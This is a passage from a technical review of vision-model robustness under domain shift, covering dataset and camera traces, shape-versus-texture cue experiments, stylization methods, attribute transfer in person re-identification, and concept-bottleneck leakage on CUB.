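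We would expect the opposite if intermediate layers transferred better because they contained less dataset bias. The finding also doesn't fit the common assumption in domain adaptation methods that features become less dependent on the domain with depth. *Inferring Latent Domains for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2021), for instance, predicts the domain from a low layer for this reason. *DomainDrop* (2023) found that domain classifiers did relatively well at every layer, so its training method suppresses domain-sensitive features throughout the network.

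### Detecting unfamiliar images

In related work, researchers look for the layer that best separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so that a system can avoid classifying images it isn't suited to. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared layers in seven families of vision models, using the model's confidence in its best guess to measure familiarity. The final layer was usually the best single layer.

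However, their method puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. It passes each layer's features through the model's own final stage, whose weights were trained on the last layer's features. Earlier features might do better with weights trained for them. Even so, averaging the scores of the final layer and a few earlier ones helped, mainly in CLIP models. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, one CLIP model wrongly accepted 45.6 per cent of unfamiliar images using the final layer alone and 29.0 per cent using selected layers together.

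*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate detector to each layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output as a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. The detector compares an image's list with the average list for the class the network predicts, and marks the image as unfamiliar if the two are not similar.

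In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the best layer for detection depended on the images. Earlier layers were better at detecting textures and the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The final layer was best for the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R and for NINCO, whose classes are outside ImageNet. Adding intermediate layers to the final one improved detection on every dataset.

A layer that makes a change easy to detect can still be good for classification. Corruption was easy to detect from earlier layers here, yet Uselis and Oh classified corrupted images better using earlier layers, and found that corruption changed those layers less than the last one. The studies used different networks and measures, but their results need not conflict. A small change that is the same in every blurred image is easy to detect but may have little effect on a classifier trained to separate horses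 from elephants.

### From containing a trace to relying on it

A feature layer can encode which dataset an image came from without reducing a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a layer has two features. The stripe feature is 1 for zebras and −1 for horses, and the sharpness feature is 0 for images from dataset A and 4 for images from dataset B. A probe can use sharpness to identify the dataset perfectly. A linear classifier with the weights (1, 0) ignores sharpness and classifies every animal correctly.

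With the weights (1, 0.5), the classifier is still always right on dataset A. On dataset B, sharpness adds 2 to every score, so horses score −1 + 2 = 1 and the classifier labels them zebras. In general, if a classifier has weights *w* and the average features of the two datasets differ by Δ, its average score differs by *w*·Δ. A probe can identify the dataset if Δ is large compared with the other variation in the features, but Δ affects the classifier only if it has a component along *w*.

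The weight on sharpness depends on the training data. If all the training images come from dataset A, sharpness never varies, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes its weight to zero. If most of the sharp training images show zebras, sharpness gets a positive weight, as grass did in the earlier zebra example.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 frozen vision models for both the presence of a trace and its effect. Linear probes on the best models trained with captions, the type that includes CLIP, were more than 80 per cent accurate at predicting how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. The test for camera traces covered 95 per cent of each photograph so that its content would give little help in identifying the camera. For every model trained with captions, a probe chose the right manufacturer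 out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

They measured the effect of compression with a classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This classifier has no weights that could ignore a trace, so every feature counts towards the distance. Suppose that a horse is at a squared distance of 4 from other horses and 6 from zebras, and that a difference in compression adds 3:

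| Reference images compressed like the test image | Distance to horses | Distance to zebras | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4 | 6 | Horse |
| None of them | 7 | 9 | Horse |
| Only the horses | 4 | 9 | Horse |
| Only the zebras | 7 | 6 | Zebra |

When all the reference images differed from the test image in compression, or when compression varied at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the images matched. When compression depended on the class, accuracy changed substantially in the models trained with captions. Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict link between class and compression is extreme, but weaker links occur in real datasets.

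In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined where the traces come from by compressing ImageNet's training images in 22 ways and varying how strongly the type of compression depended on an image's class. When the two were unrelated, a ResNet-50 trained on the images kept almost no trace of compression. As the link became stronger, the trace became easier to read from the features and interfered more with class predictions. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link. Traces of resizing and of the camera also became easier to read, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

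This is good experimental evidence that training on classes teaches a model any cue that predicts them. But the same can happen when training on attributes. In captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. If photographers also used long lenses for most spotted animals, a "spotted" detector could pick up traces of the lens.

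Traces of this kind can be strong enough for a network to classify images without seeing their content. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe earlier experiments in which a network was given only a blank-looking 20×20-pixel square from the corner of each image. On a set of face photographs, it identified the person about 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for guessing. Presumably the lighting or camera settings differed between people's photographs.

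The source of a medical image affects what a model predicts from it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that features of tissue images predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study of 20 models found that standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for the hospital reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

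Removing more information about the domain from a network doesn't necessarily make it generalise better. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, two training methods scored 97 and 98 per cent on rotated digits from a new domain, although a probe on the last feature layer identified the domain with 55 per cent accuracy for one method and 26 per cent for the other. On PACS, networks whose features made the domain easier to predict tended to generalise better, while on VLCS they mostly generalised worse.

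Removing compression and camera traces from a network's features may also remove attributes. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the influence of these traces by randomly changing the colours of the training images, blurring some and turning others grey. These changes train a network to rely less on colour and fine texture, which contain the traces but are also attributes. Blurring alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet's classes only slightly, but that test doesn't measure how well a classifier could still recognise "red" or "furry" from the features.

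## Experiments that alter colour, shape or texture

Most domain shifts damage some visual cues more than others, although the argument for attribute-like features is the same for colour, texture and shape. A grey-scale photograph of a zebra loses the colour but keeps the stripes and the outline. A quick sketch may keep only the outline, while a blurred photograph keeps the colour and loses the stripes. An attribute can therefore transfer well under one shift and badly under another. Researchers have studied this by altering images, either to find out which cues a network relies on or to train it to rely on different ones.

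### Cat outlines with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed 160 pictures of objects to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Both recognised nearly all of the objects, in colour and in grey-scale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider for drawings of the edges. The networks may have needed texture, which such pictures lack, or they may have made errors because they had never trained on silhouettes or edge drawings.

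To get around this, Geirhos and colleagues made images that look more like photographs but contain two conflicting cues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The answer "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision, and the shape bias is

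shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

If a network assigns 20 images to the shape's class, 60 to the texture's class and 20 to other classes, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet was the cause, because its classes are easy to recognise from small patches. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones, even when it was trained on repainted pictures. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures did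 so for 79.0 per cent of them, and its shape bias was 81 per cent.

The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4 per cent on repainted pictures, while the one trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs. This suggests that shape transfers better than texture, although the repainted pictures were also more varied, which could improve transfer by itself.

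### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out several faults in the test. The transferred "texture" includes colour and fragments of outline. It also covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

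The shape bias also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that gets the shape right in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent. It has the same shape bias as a network that gets the shape right in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent. This problem arises in practice because many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all of ImageNet's classes, the networks got the shape right in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent.

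Kim and colleagues made a new test that uses separate images for shape and texture. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes. For a standard ResNet-50, the texture score made up 0.49 of the sum of the two scores, compared with a texture bias of 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

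The even balance is partly due to the choice of classes, since Kim and colleagues looked for ones that people and networks could recognise from a single cue. Their comparison of 32 differently trained ResNet-50s is more informative. The networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score higher on both shape and texture, so getting better at one cue doesn't require getting worse at the other.

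### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much of a network's accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as heads and wheels. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

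Twenty people and twelve networks sorted the results into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and six of the networks:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
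| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Every network's performance fell most when the shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and depend mainly on local shape.

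The alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. In a separate check with almost the same settings, Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52 per cent of an image's texture by their measures, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of its shape. Smoothing, as the milder alteration, should do less harm. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. When they drew only these edges onto intact images, using an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, against 7 per cent with full shuffling. The false edges account for part of the damage, but not most of it.

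Comparing networks on the same alteration avoids this problem. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, with no change to its design. CLIP came closest to people on nearly every alteration. So how much a network relies on a cue depends heavily on its training, and the numbers from 2018 apply only to particular networks rather than to convolutional networks in general.

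Reliance also varies by class. Of all ImageNet classes, 88 per cent depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among those that depended unusually little on local shape, presumably because a small patch of stripes or kernels is enough to identify them.

### Medical and satellite images

The balance between cues differs for other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical datasets and five datasets of satellite and aerial images, then weakened the same three cues.

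Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Colour helps to diagnose skin lesions and stained tissue samples, so a classifier that ignored it would lose useful information. But studies of pathology models have found that hospitals stain tissue differently, so colour in these images can vary with the domain as well as the diagnosis.

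Smoothing the texture of the satellite and aerial images lowered accuracy substantially in all five datasets. Fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably. Networks that started from ImageNet weights depended somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour, so part of a network's reliance on a cue can come from its earlier training.

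All of these experiments altered images from the same source as the training images. They show which cues a network uses on images from that source, but a cue that matters in one hospital's images may be unreliable in another's. Testing whether a cue stays reliable requires images from a different domain.

### Training on repainted pictures

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, repainted images from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four domains and tested it on the fourth. During training, each image had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the style of a random painting.

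The network was right on 65.7 per cent of the sketches when trained on unaltered images. The usual random crops, flips and colour changes raised this to 71.9 per cent, and repainting raised it further to 78.9 per cent.

In a variant of the method, Somavarapu and colleagues took styles from the training domains instead of an outside collection of paintings. Accuracy on sketches was 79.6 per cent with styles from the cartoons alone, 74.5 with styles from the paintings in PACS and 74.0 with styles from the photographs. Cartoons have flat surfaces and drawn outlines, much like sketches, so some of the gain may come from making the training images look more like the test images rather than from teaching the network to ignore texture in general.

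When Somavarapu and colleagues raised the chance of repainting an image from 10 to 100 per cent, accuracy fell from 78.8 to 72.1 per cent on cartoons and from 78.9 to 75.4 per cent on sketches. One reason may be that the network then never sees an original texture or an unaltered outline.

They also checked whether the network had lost its information about texture. They made cue-conflict images from sketches and fitted linear probes to the last feature layer:

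| Training | Shape bias | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100.0% |
| Crops, flips and colour changes | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with repainting | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% |

Repainting made shape easier to read but left texture almost perfectly readable. It seems mainly to have changed how heavily the classifier weighted each cue, as in the zebra example, where a network keeps stripes and grass as separate features. The texture score is less impressive than it seems, because a probe on an untrained network already reached 63.8 per cent.

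### Scrambling style inside the network

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, changed the features instead of the images. They define the style of an image as the mean and the standard deviation of each filter's responses over all positions, and its content as the pattern of responses that remains. During training, their method replaces a response *z* with

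*z*′ = *s*′(*z* − *m*)/*s* + *m*′,

where *m* and *s* are the image's own mean and standard deviation for that filter, and *m*′ and *s*′ are a random mixture of its values with those of another image.

Suppose a stripe filter gives the responses 1 and 3 at two positions, so the mean *m* is 2 and the standard deviation *s* is 1. If the new values are *m*′ = 10 and *s*′ = 2, the responses become 8 and 12. The second position still has the stronger response, but the average no longer indicates how stripy the image is. Much of the evidence for an attribute like "striped" therefore counts as style under this definition, and the method is designed to make that evidence unreliable.

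The method also trains an extra network to predict the class from style alone, and adjusts the main network's lower layers so that this prediction fails.

The next table compares both approaches on PACS. All the networks are ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. The plain network is Nam and colleagues' own baseline.

| Test domain | Plain network | Scrambled style (Nam and colleagues) | Repainted images (Somavarapu and colleagues) |
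|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.4% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Paintings | 78.1% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Cartoons | 75.1% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Sketches | 68.4% | 76.3% | 78.9% |

Weakening style helped most on sketches and hardly at all on photographs, where the plain network was already right 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that reliance on texture is one reason networks fail on sketches. The last two columns come from different training set-ups, so the small differences between them mean little.

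A harder test used photographs as the only training domain. The plain network recognised 29.1 per cent of the sketches, about twice the rate of guessing among seven classes, and scrambling the style raised this to 40.7 per cent. Texture is therefore only part of the problem. Sketches also simplify and distort an object's shape, and changing the texture of photographs does not prepare a network for that.

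Nam and colleagues also varied the depth at which they scrambled style. Accuracy was highest when they scrambled it after the third of the network's four blocks. Scrambling at lower blocks helped less, and they suggest that scrambling at the top destroys information about the object. This result counts against the claim about depth, because scrambling intermediate features should help little if they are already free of domain-specific style. It fits better with the finding that a probe can predict an image's domain most easily from the middle blocks.

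### Classifying by contours alone

Narayanan, Rajendran and Kimia (2021), in *Shape-Biased Domain Generalization via Shock Graph Embeddings*, went further and discarded colour and surface appearance entirely. Their program finds the contours in an image and computes a kind of skeleton from them. The skeleton is made up of the points where fires would meet if they started along all the contours at once and spread at equal speed. For a giraffe, the skeleton includes long branches for the neck and legs. A small neural network then classifies the skeleton.

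They compared this with image networks that had not trained on ImageNet, because their own network had not either:

| Test domain | Contours only | Best image network in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Paintings | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| Cartoons | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| Sketches | 54.2% | 37.7% |

Contours led by more than 16 points on sketches but did worse than the best image network on the other three domains, especially paintings. Narayanan and colleagues explain that paintings and cartoons often depict texture with lines, which the program treats as contours. A "shape" detector can therefore also pick up texture.

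ResNet-18s with ImageNet weights reached 68 to 79 per cent accuracy on the sketches, so a large and varied training set helped more than the restriction to contours. On coloured digits, where colour misleads the usual networks, the contour method was about 72 per cent accurate whichever way colour and class were related.

### When more reliance on shape does not help

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on repainted pictures also made networks more robust to noise and most other distortions, and they attributed this to the networks' greater reliance on shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by increasing reliance on shape in other ways. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using different altered pictures alongside ordinary photographs. They counted shape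 decisions on 100 cue-conflict images and measured accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training pictures | Shape decisions out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps made more shape decisions than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted images than the one trained on photographs alone. The most robust network made fewer than half as many shape decisions as the one trained on edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training images makes networks robust, and that the greater reliance on shape is a by-product.

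In a further test, they kept the filters of an ordinary network fixed and used blurred images to adjust only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent, so the filters must already have been able to extract enough information from them. Similarly, retraining only the first block repaired the damage from corruption in other networks.

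Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, examined whether shape bias predicts generalisation across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They also tested corrupted images, sketches and other renderings, and deliberate attacks, and found that shape bias could not predict how well a network generalises overall. However, they measured shape bias with the cue-conflict test, so the faults of that test affect their result. With the newer images of Kim and colleagues, a stronger preference for shape went with higher ImageNet accuracy.

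These results are compatible with the gains on sketches. Shape is the obvious cue in a sketch, but noise damages outlines as well as textures, so a network that relies on clean edges may perform poorly on noisy images.

### Which cues survive which shifts

The grey-scale and blur experiments provide separate evidence on texture and shape. When Burgert and colleagues combined grey-scale with shuffling or smoothing so that only texture or shape remained, their networks could still use whichever was left, though shape was more useful. By the researchers' measures, an ordinary blur left 35 per cent of an image's texture and 66 per cent of its shape. The remaining shape is mostly coarse. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted pictures did worse than an ordinary one on blurred images, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges.

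Changing the background does not alter the object, so all the object's cues should remain. The Waterbirds experiments with grey backgrounds support this for the bird as a whole, but they did not test its colour, texture and shape separately.

Evidence on new cameras is also indirect. The nearest test is VLCS, whose four photo collections differ in subject and viewpoint as well as in how people took the pictures. Repainting brought no clear benefit there, with an average accuracy of 73.8 per cent against 73.9 for the best earlier method. The contour method averaged 57.2 per cent, against 53.5 for the best image network without ImageNet training. This is weak evidence that shape remains useful across collections, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the camera.

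The table shows how each shift affects the object's own cues. Entries marked "experiment" come from a study that measured or manipulated the cue under that shift, while those marked "reasoning" are inferred only from what the shift does to an image.

| Shift | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale | Lost (reasoning) | Survives (experiment) | Survives (experiment) |
| Sketch | Mostly lost (reasoning) | Mostly lost or misleading (experiment) | Partly survives (experiment) |
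| Blur | Mostly survives (reasoning) | Weakened (experiment) | Survives in coarse form (experiment) |
| New background | Survives (reasoning) | Survives (reasoning) | Survives if the object stands out (reasoning) |
| New camera | May change (reasoning) | May lose detail or gain noise (reasoning) | Mostly survives (reasoning) |

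## Systems built on shared attributes and how they performed

Several research groups have built systems on the idea that different classes or datasets share attributes, and most report higher accuracy than earlier methods. These gains support the idea only if the shared attributes caused them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much its accuracy drops.

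### Attribute detectors for unfamiliar classes

Gan and colleagues, who treat each class as a domain, wanted a "furry" detector trained on some animals to work on others. Their method takes the features of a network trained to recognise objects and builds new features from them, with three aims:

- The new features should vary as much as possible over all the images.
- The average features of different classes should be close together.
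- Images with similar attribute labels should have similar features.

For the second aim, the method keeps the distributional variance small:

*V* = (1/*C*) Σ ‖μ*c* − μ‖²,

where *C* is the number of classes, μ*c* is the average of class *c*, and μ is the average of all the class averages. If zebras average 4 on some feature and horses average 0, then μ = 2 and *V* = 4.

This aim can also remove useful attribute information. If every zebra is striped and no horse is, stripes are a difference between the class averages, so reducing *V* weakens the stripe information too. The third aim counteracts this by using the attribute labels.

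The next table compares ordinary detectors with two versions of the method, all tested on classes missing from the training set. The detection score is the chance that a detector ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Test classes | Task | Ordinary detectors | First two aims | All three aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animals | Detect attributes | 78.9% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
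| 50 birds | Detect attributes | 72.1% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| 12 everyday objects | Detect attributes | 77.4% | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| 10 animals | Name the class | 58.9% | 63.6% | 73.8% |
| 50 birds | Name the class | 39.8% | 42.4% | 43.7% |

Ordinary detectors ranked pairs of animal pictures wrongly about 21 per cent of the time and pairs of bird pictures 28 per cent. Gan and colleagues give no scores for the training classes, so we can't tell how many of these errors come from applying the detectors to new classes. Some may occur because the attributes are hard to see.

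The improvement from making the classes more alike is better evidence. The detection score rose by 4 to 5 points, even though both sets of detectors started from the same network features. Class-specific cues had probably been misleading the ordinary detectors, as the argument for attributes assumes. But the new features also involve a non-linear transformation that the ordinary detectors lacked, and no experiment tests that transformation alone.

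The gains depended on the attribute. The full method improved detection of 71 of the 85 animal attributes, including "muscle" and "domestic", which apply to animals that look very different. It could not improve "yellow", because the ordinary detector was already almost perfect. That high score does not necessarily show that a visual attribute transfers without help. All animals of a class have the same labels in this dataset, so with only ten test classes a detector can score well by picking out one or two kinds of animal.

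The everyday objects come closest to testing a change of domain, since their pictures come from a different collection than the training pictures. The method's gain in detection was largest on these objects, at 7.3 points. These results are not evidence for intermediate layers, because the original features come from near the top of the network. Those features already contained information about attributes, mixed with information about the classes.

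### Matching people across camera networks

In person re-identification, a system must match a picture of a pedestrian to pictures of the same person from other cameras. Lin and colleagues trained a network on one labelled dataset, then used shared attributes such as age group and clothing colour to adapt it to unlabelled pictures of different people in another place.

The network is a ResNet-50 with one classifier for a person's identity and one for each attribute. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

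total = identity + 0.1 × attributes + attribute alignment + feature alignment.

The first two measure errors on the labelled dataset. The other two measure how much the network's outputs differ between the datasets. One compares the outputs of the attribute classifiers, and the other compares the 2,048 features that feed all the classifiers. Lin and colleagues call these features "mid-level" because of their content (some respond to green shorts or a red backpack), although they come from the last feature layer.

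Both alignment losses use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of numbers by their average similarity. The similarity of two numbers *a* and *b* is

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2α),

where α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a source S and a target T,

MMD² = average *k* within S + average *k* within T − 2 × average *k* between S and T.

Suppose a backpack detector outputs 1 for "backpack" and 0 for "no backpack", and α = 1. Equal outputs then have a similarity of 1, and different outputs 0.607. Three of five source pictures show a backpack, but only one of five target pictures does. Averaged over all pairs, the similarity is 0.811 within the source, 0.874 within the target and 0.780 between them. This gives MMD² = 0.126, which would be 0 if backpacks were equally common in both sets.

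Lin and colleagues tested the parts of their system on Market-1501, with 1,501 people and six cameras, and DukeMTMC-reID, with 1,404 people and eight cameras. The scores show how often the closest match was the right person:

| Trained on | Aligned | Market to Duke | Duke to Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Nothing | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| Attributes | Attributes | 15.8% | 35.5% |
| Identities | Nothing | 37.6% | 48.2% |
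| Identities | Features | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Both | Nothing | 41.7% | 52.2% |
| Both | Both | 45.3% | 56.7% |

Attributes alone worked badly, which Lin and colleagues blame on having too few labels (27 in one dataset and 23 in the other) to distinguish hundreds of people. That can't be the whole explanation, because alignment roughly doubled the scores with the same labels. The attribute features must have worked much less well after the move between camera networks, even though the attributes exist in both.

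Adding attribute labels to identity labels gained about 4 points in both directions without any alignment. This is fairly clean evidence that learning attributes improves transfer, though any additional labels might have had a similar effect. Feature alignment, which needs no attribute labels, improved the network trained on identities by 4.5 and 5.2 points.

Attribute alignment may not contribute anything to the full system's performance. The full system adds both attribute labels and attribute alignment to a network that uses identity labels and feature alignment, and it scores only 3.2 to 3.3 points higher. The attribute labels alone could account for all of that gain.

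### When places differ in their attributes

In *Unsupervised and self-adaptative techniques for cross-domain person re-identification*, Bertocco, Andaló and Rocha (2021) object to methods that use a fixed list of attributes, because attributes may differ from place to place, for instance when one dataset comes from an airport and the other from a shopping centre. They credit Lin and colleagues with also aligning learned features.

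The MMD has a related problem even when both places have the same attributes. In the backpack example, the detector made no mistakes, but the MMD was above zero because backpacks were more common in the source. The network could bring the MMD to zero by falsely reporting two extra backpacks in the target pictures. The attribute loss would not penalise these errors, because the target pictures have no labels. Alignment is therefore safest when attributes are about equally common in both places.

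Later methods did much better without attribute labels. The one that Bertocco and colleagues propose trains a network on a labelled dataset and then repeats these steps on the new, unlabelled one:

1. Compute the features of all the pictures and group similar ones into clusters.
2. Discard pictures that fit no cluster, and clusters whose pictures all come from one camera.
3. Treat each remaining cluster as one person.
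4. Train the network to bring pictures of this supposed person from different cameras closer together, and to push other people's pictures away.

With a single ResNet-50, the new method's closest match was right 81.7 per cent of the time from Market to Duke and 89.6 per cent from Duke to Market, compared with 45.3 and 56.7 per cent for the attribute system. The new method also requires a record of which camera took each picture, but that is much easier to record than attributes. Three networks together still reached 82.4 and 89.5 per cent when they started from ImageNet weights and had no labelled pictures of people.

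These networks evidently learn to tell people apart in the new place mostly from that place's own pictures. This makes shared attributes less important when there are plenty of unlabelled pictures. It doesn't show that attribute features transfer badly, since the method retrains the features instead of transferring them unchanged. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Unsupervised Person Re-Identification*, also found that clustering methods had an advantage, but they warn that any adaptation from a labelled dataset may fail when the two datasets look very different.

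### Predicting the attributes first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of attributes, or "concepts", and then predicts the class from this list alone. The attribute systems of 2009 had the same two steps, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) built them into one neural network. The prediction for an image *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* computes a score for each attribute and *f* turns the scores into a class. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see how the class changes.

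There are three ways to train such a model. Independent training fits *f* to the true attributes and *g* to the images, separately. Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to its predictions. Joint training fits both together by minimising

class loss + λ × attribute loss,

where a small λ lets the model bend the attributes to suit the classes.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Models trained independently classified the species correctly 76.0 per cent of the time and models trained jointly 80.1 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for a standard network. About 97 per cent of the attribute predictions were right. Classifying birds through their attributes therefore slightly reduces accuracy on familiar images.

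The bottleneck models and the standard network were also tested on changed backgrounds. Each species appeared in front of its own type of scene in the training images, and these pairings were changed in the test images. The bottleneck models made fewer errors than the standard network.

A plausible reason is that an attribute such as "black wings" belongs to many species and therefore appears in front of many backgrounds. A network can identify a species from one background, but no single background helps it much in detecting an attribute. Because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels, a network could still get every attribute right by recognising the species from its background, but it would have to learn many backgrounds for each attribute.

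This is some of the best evidence that attributes can help a classifier ignore a spurious cue. But the bottleneck models also learned from 112 extra labels per image. On ordinary images, a network that predicted species and attributes side by side, without a bottleneck, had the lowest error, at 16.2 per cent. The extra labels may therefore account for much of the benefit, even when the class prediction doesn't have to depend on them.

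### What the attribute scores contain

These models are more accurate on CUB than the attributes seem to allow. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the attributes people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. A single online worker marked each photograph, so the labels contain errors. Images also contain finer detail than yes-or-no labels, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models' attribute scores carry other information about the species.

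One cause is that every bird of a species gets the same attribute labels. These labels match what people marked in the individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, often because a wing or tail is out of view. A model that gets 97 per cent of the species' labels right must be predicting attributes that are not visible. It can do so by recognising the species first and inferring the attributes from it, although it was meant to infer the species from the attributes.

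Another cause is that the scores are continuous. Suppose two species both have red wings, and one scores about 0.90 for "red wings" while the other scores about 0.99. Both scores mean "yes", but the class predictor can separate the species with a cut-off at 0.95, an effect researchers call leakage.

Saralajew and colleagues tested where the leaked information came from by limiting how much of the image each attribute detector used. A new classifier could identify the species from the attribute scores 72 per cent of the time when the network's features covered the whole image, but only 43 per cent of the time when each feature covered a small patch. The lower figure is close to the accuracy that the human labels support.

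Even detectors limited to small patches often relied on the wrong part of the image. With species-level labels, they used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already reported that learned concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

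A tail detector that relies on the head has the same weakness as the wheel detector that responded to metal. It works as long as heads and tails go together as they did in training, but fails on a new species with a familiar tail and a different head. High attribute accuracy on the training species is therefore weak evidence that a detector will transfer.

Leakage can help when the list of attributes is too short to separate the classes, as it is for CUB, because the extra information can make up for what the list lacks. But that information may become unreliable when the images change.

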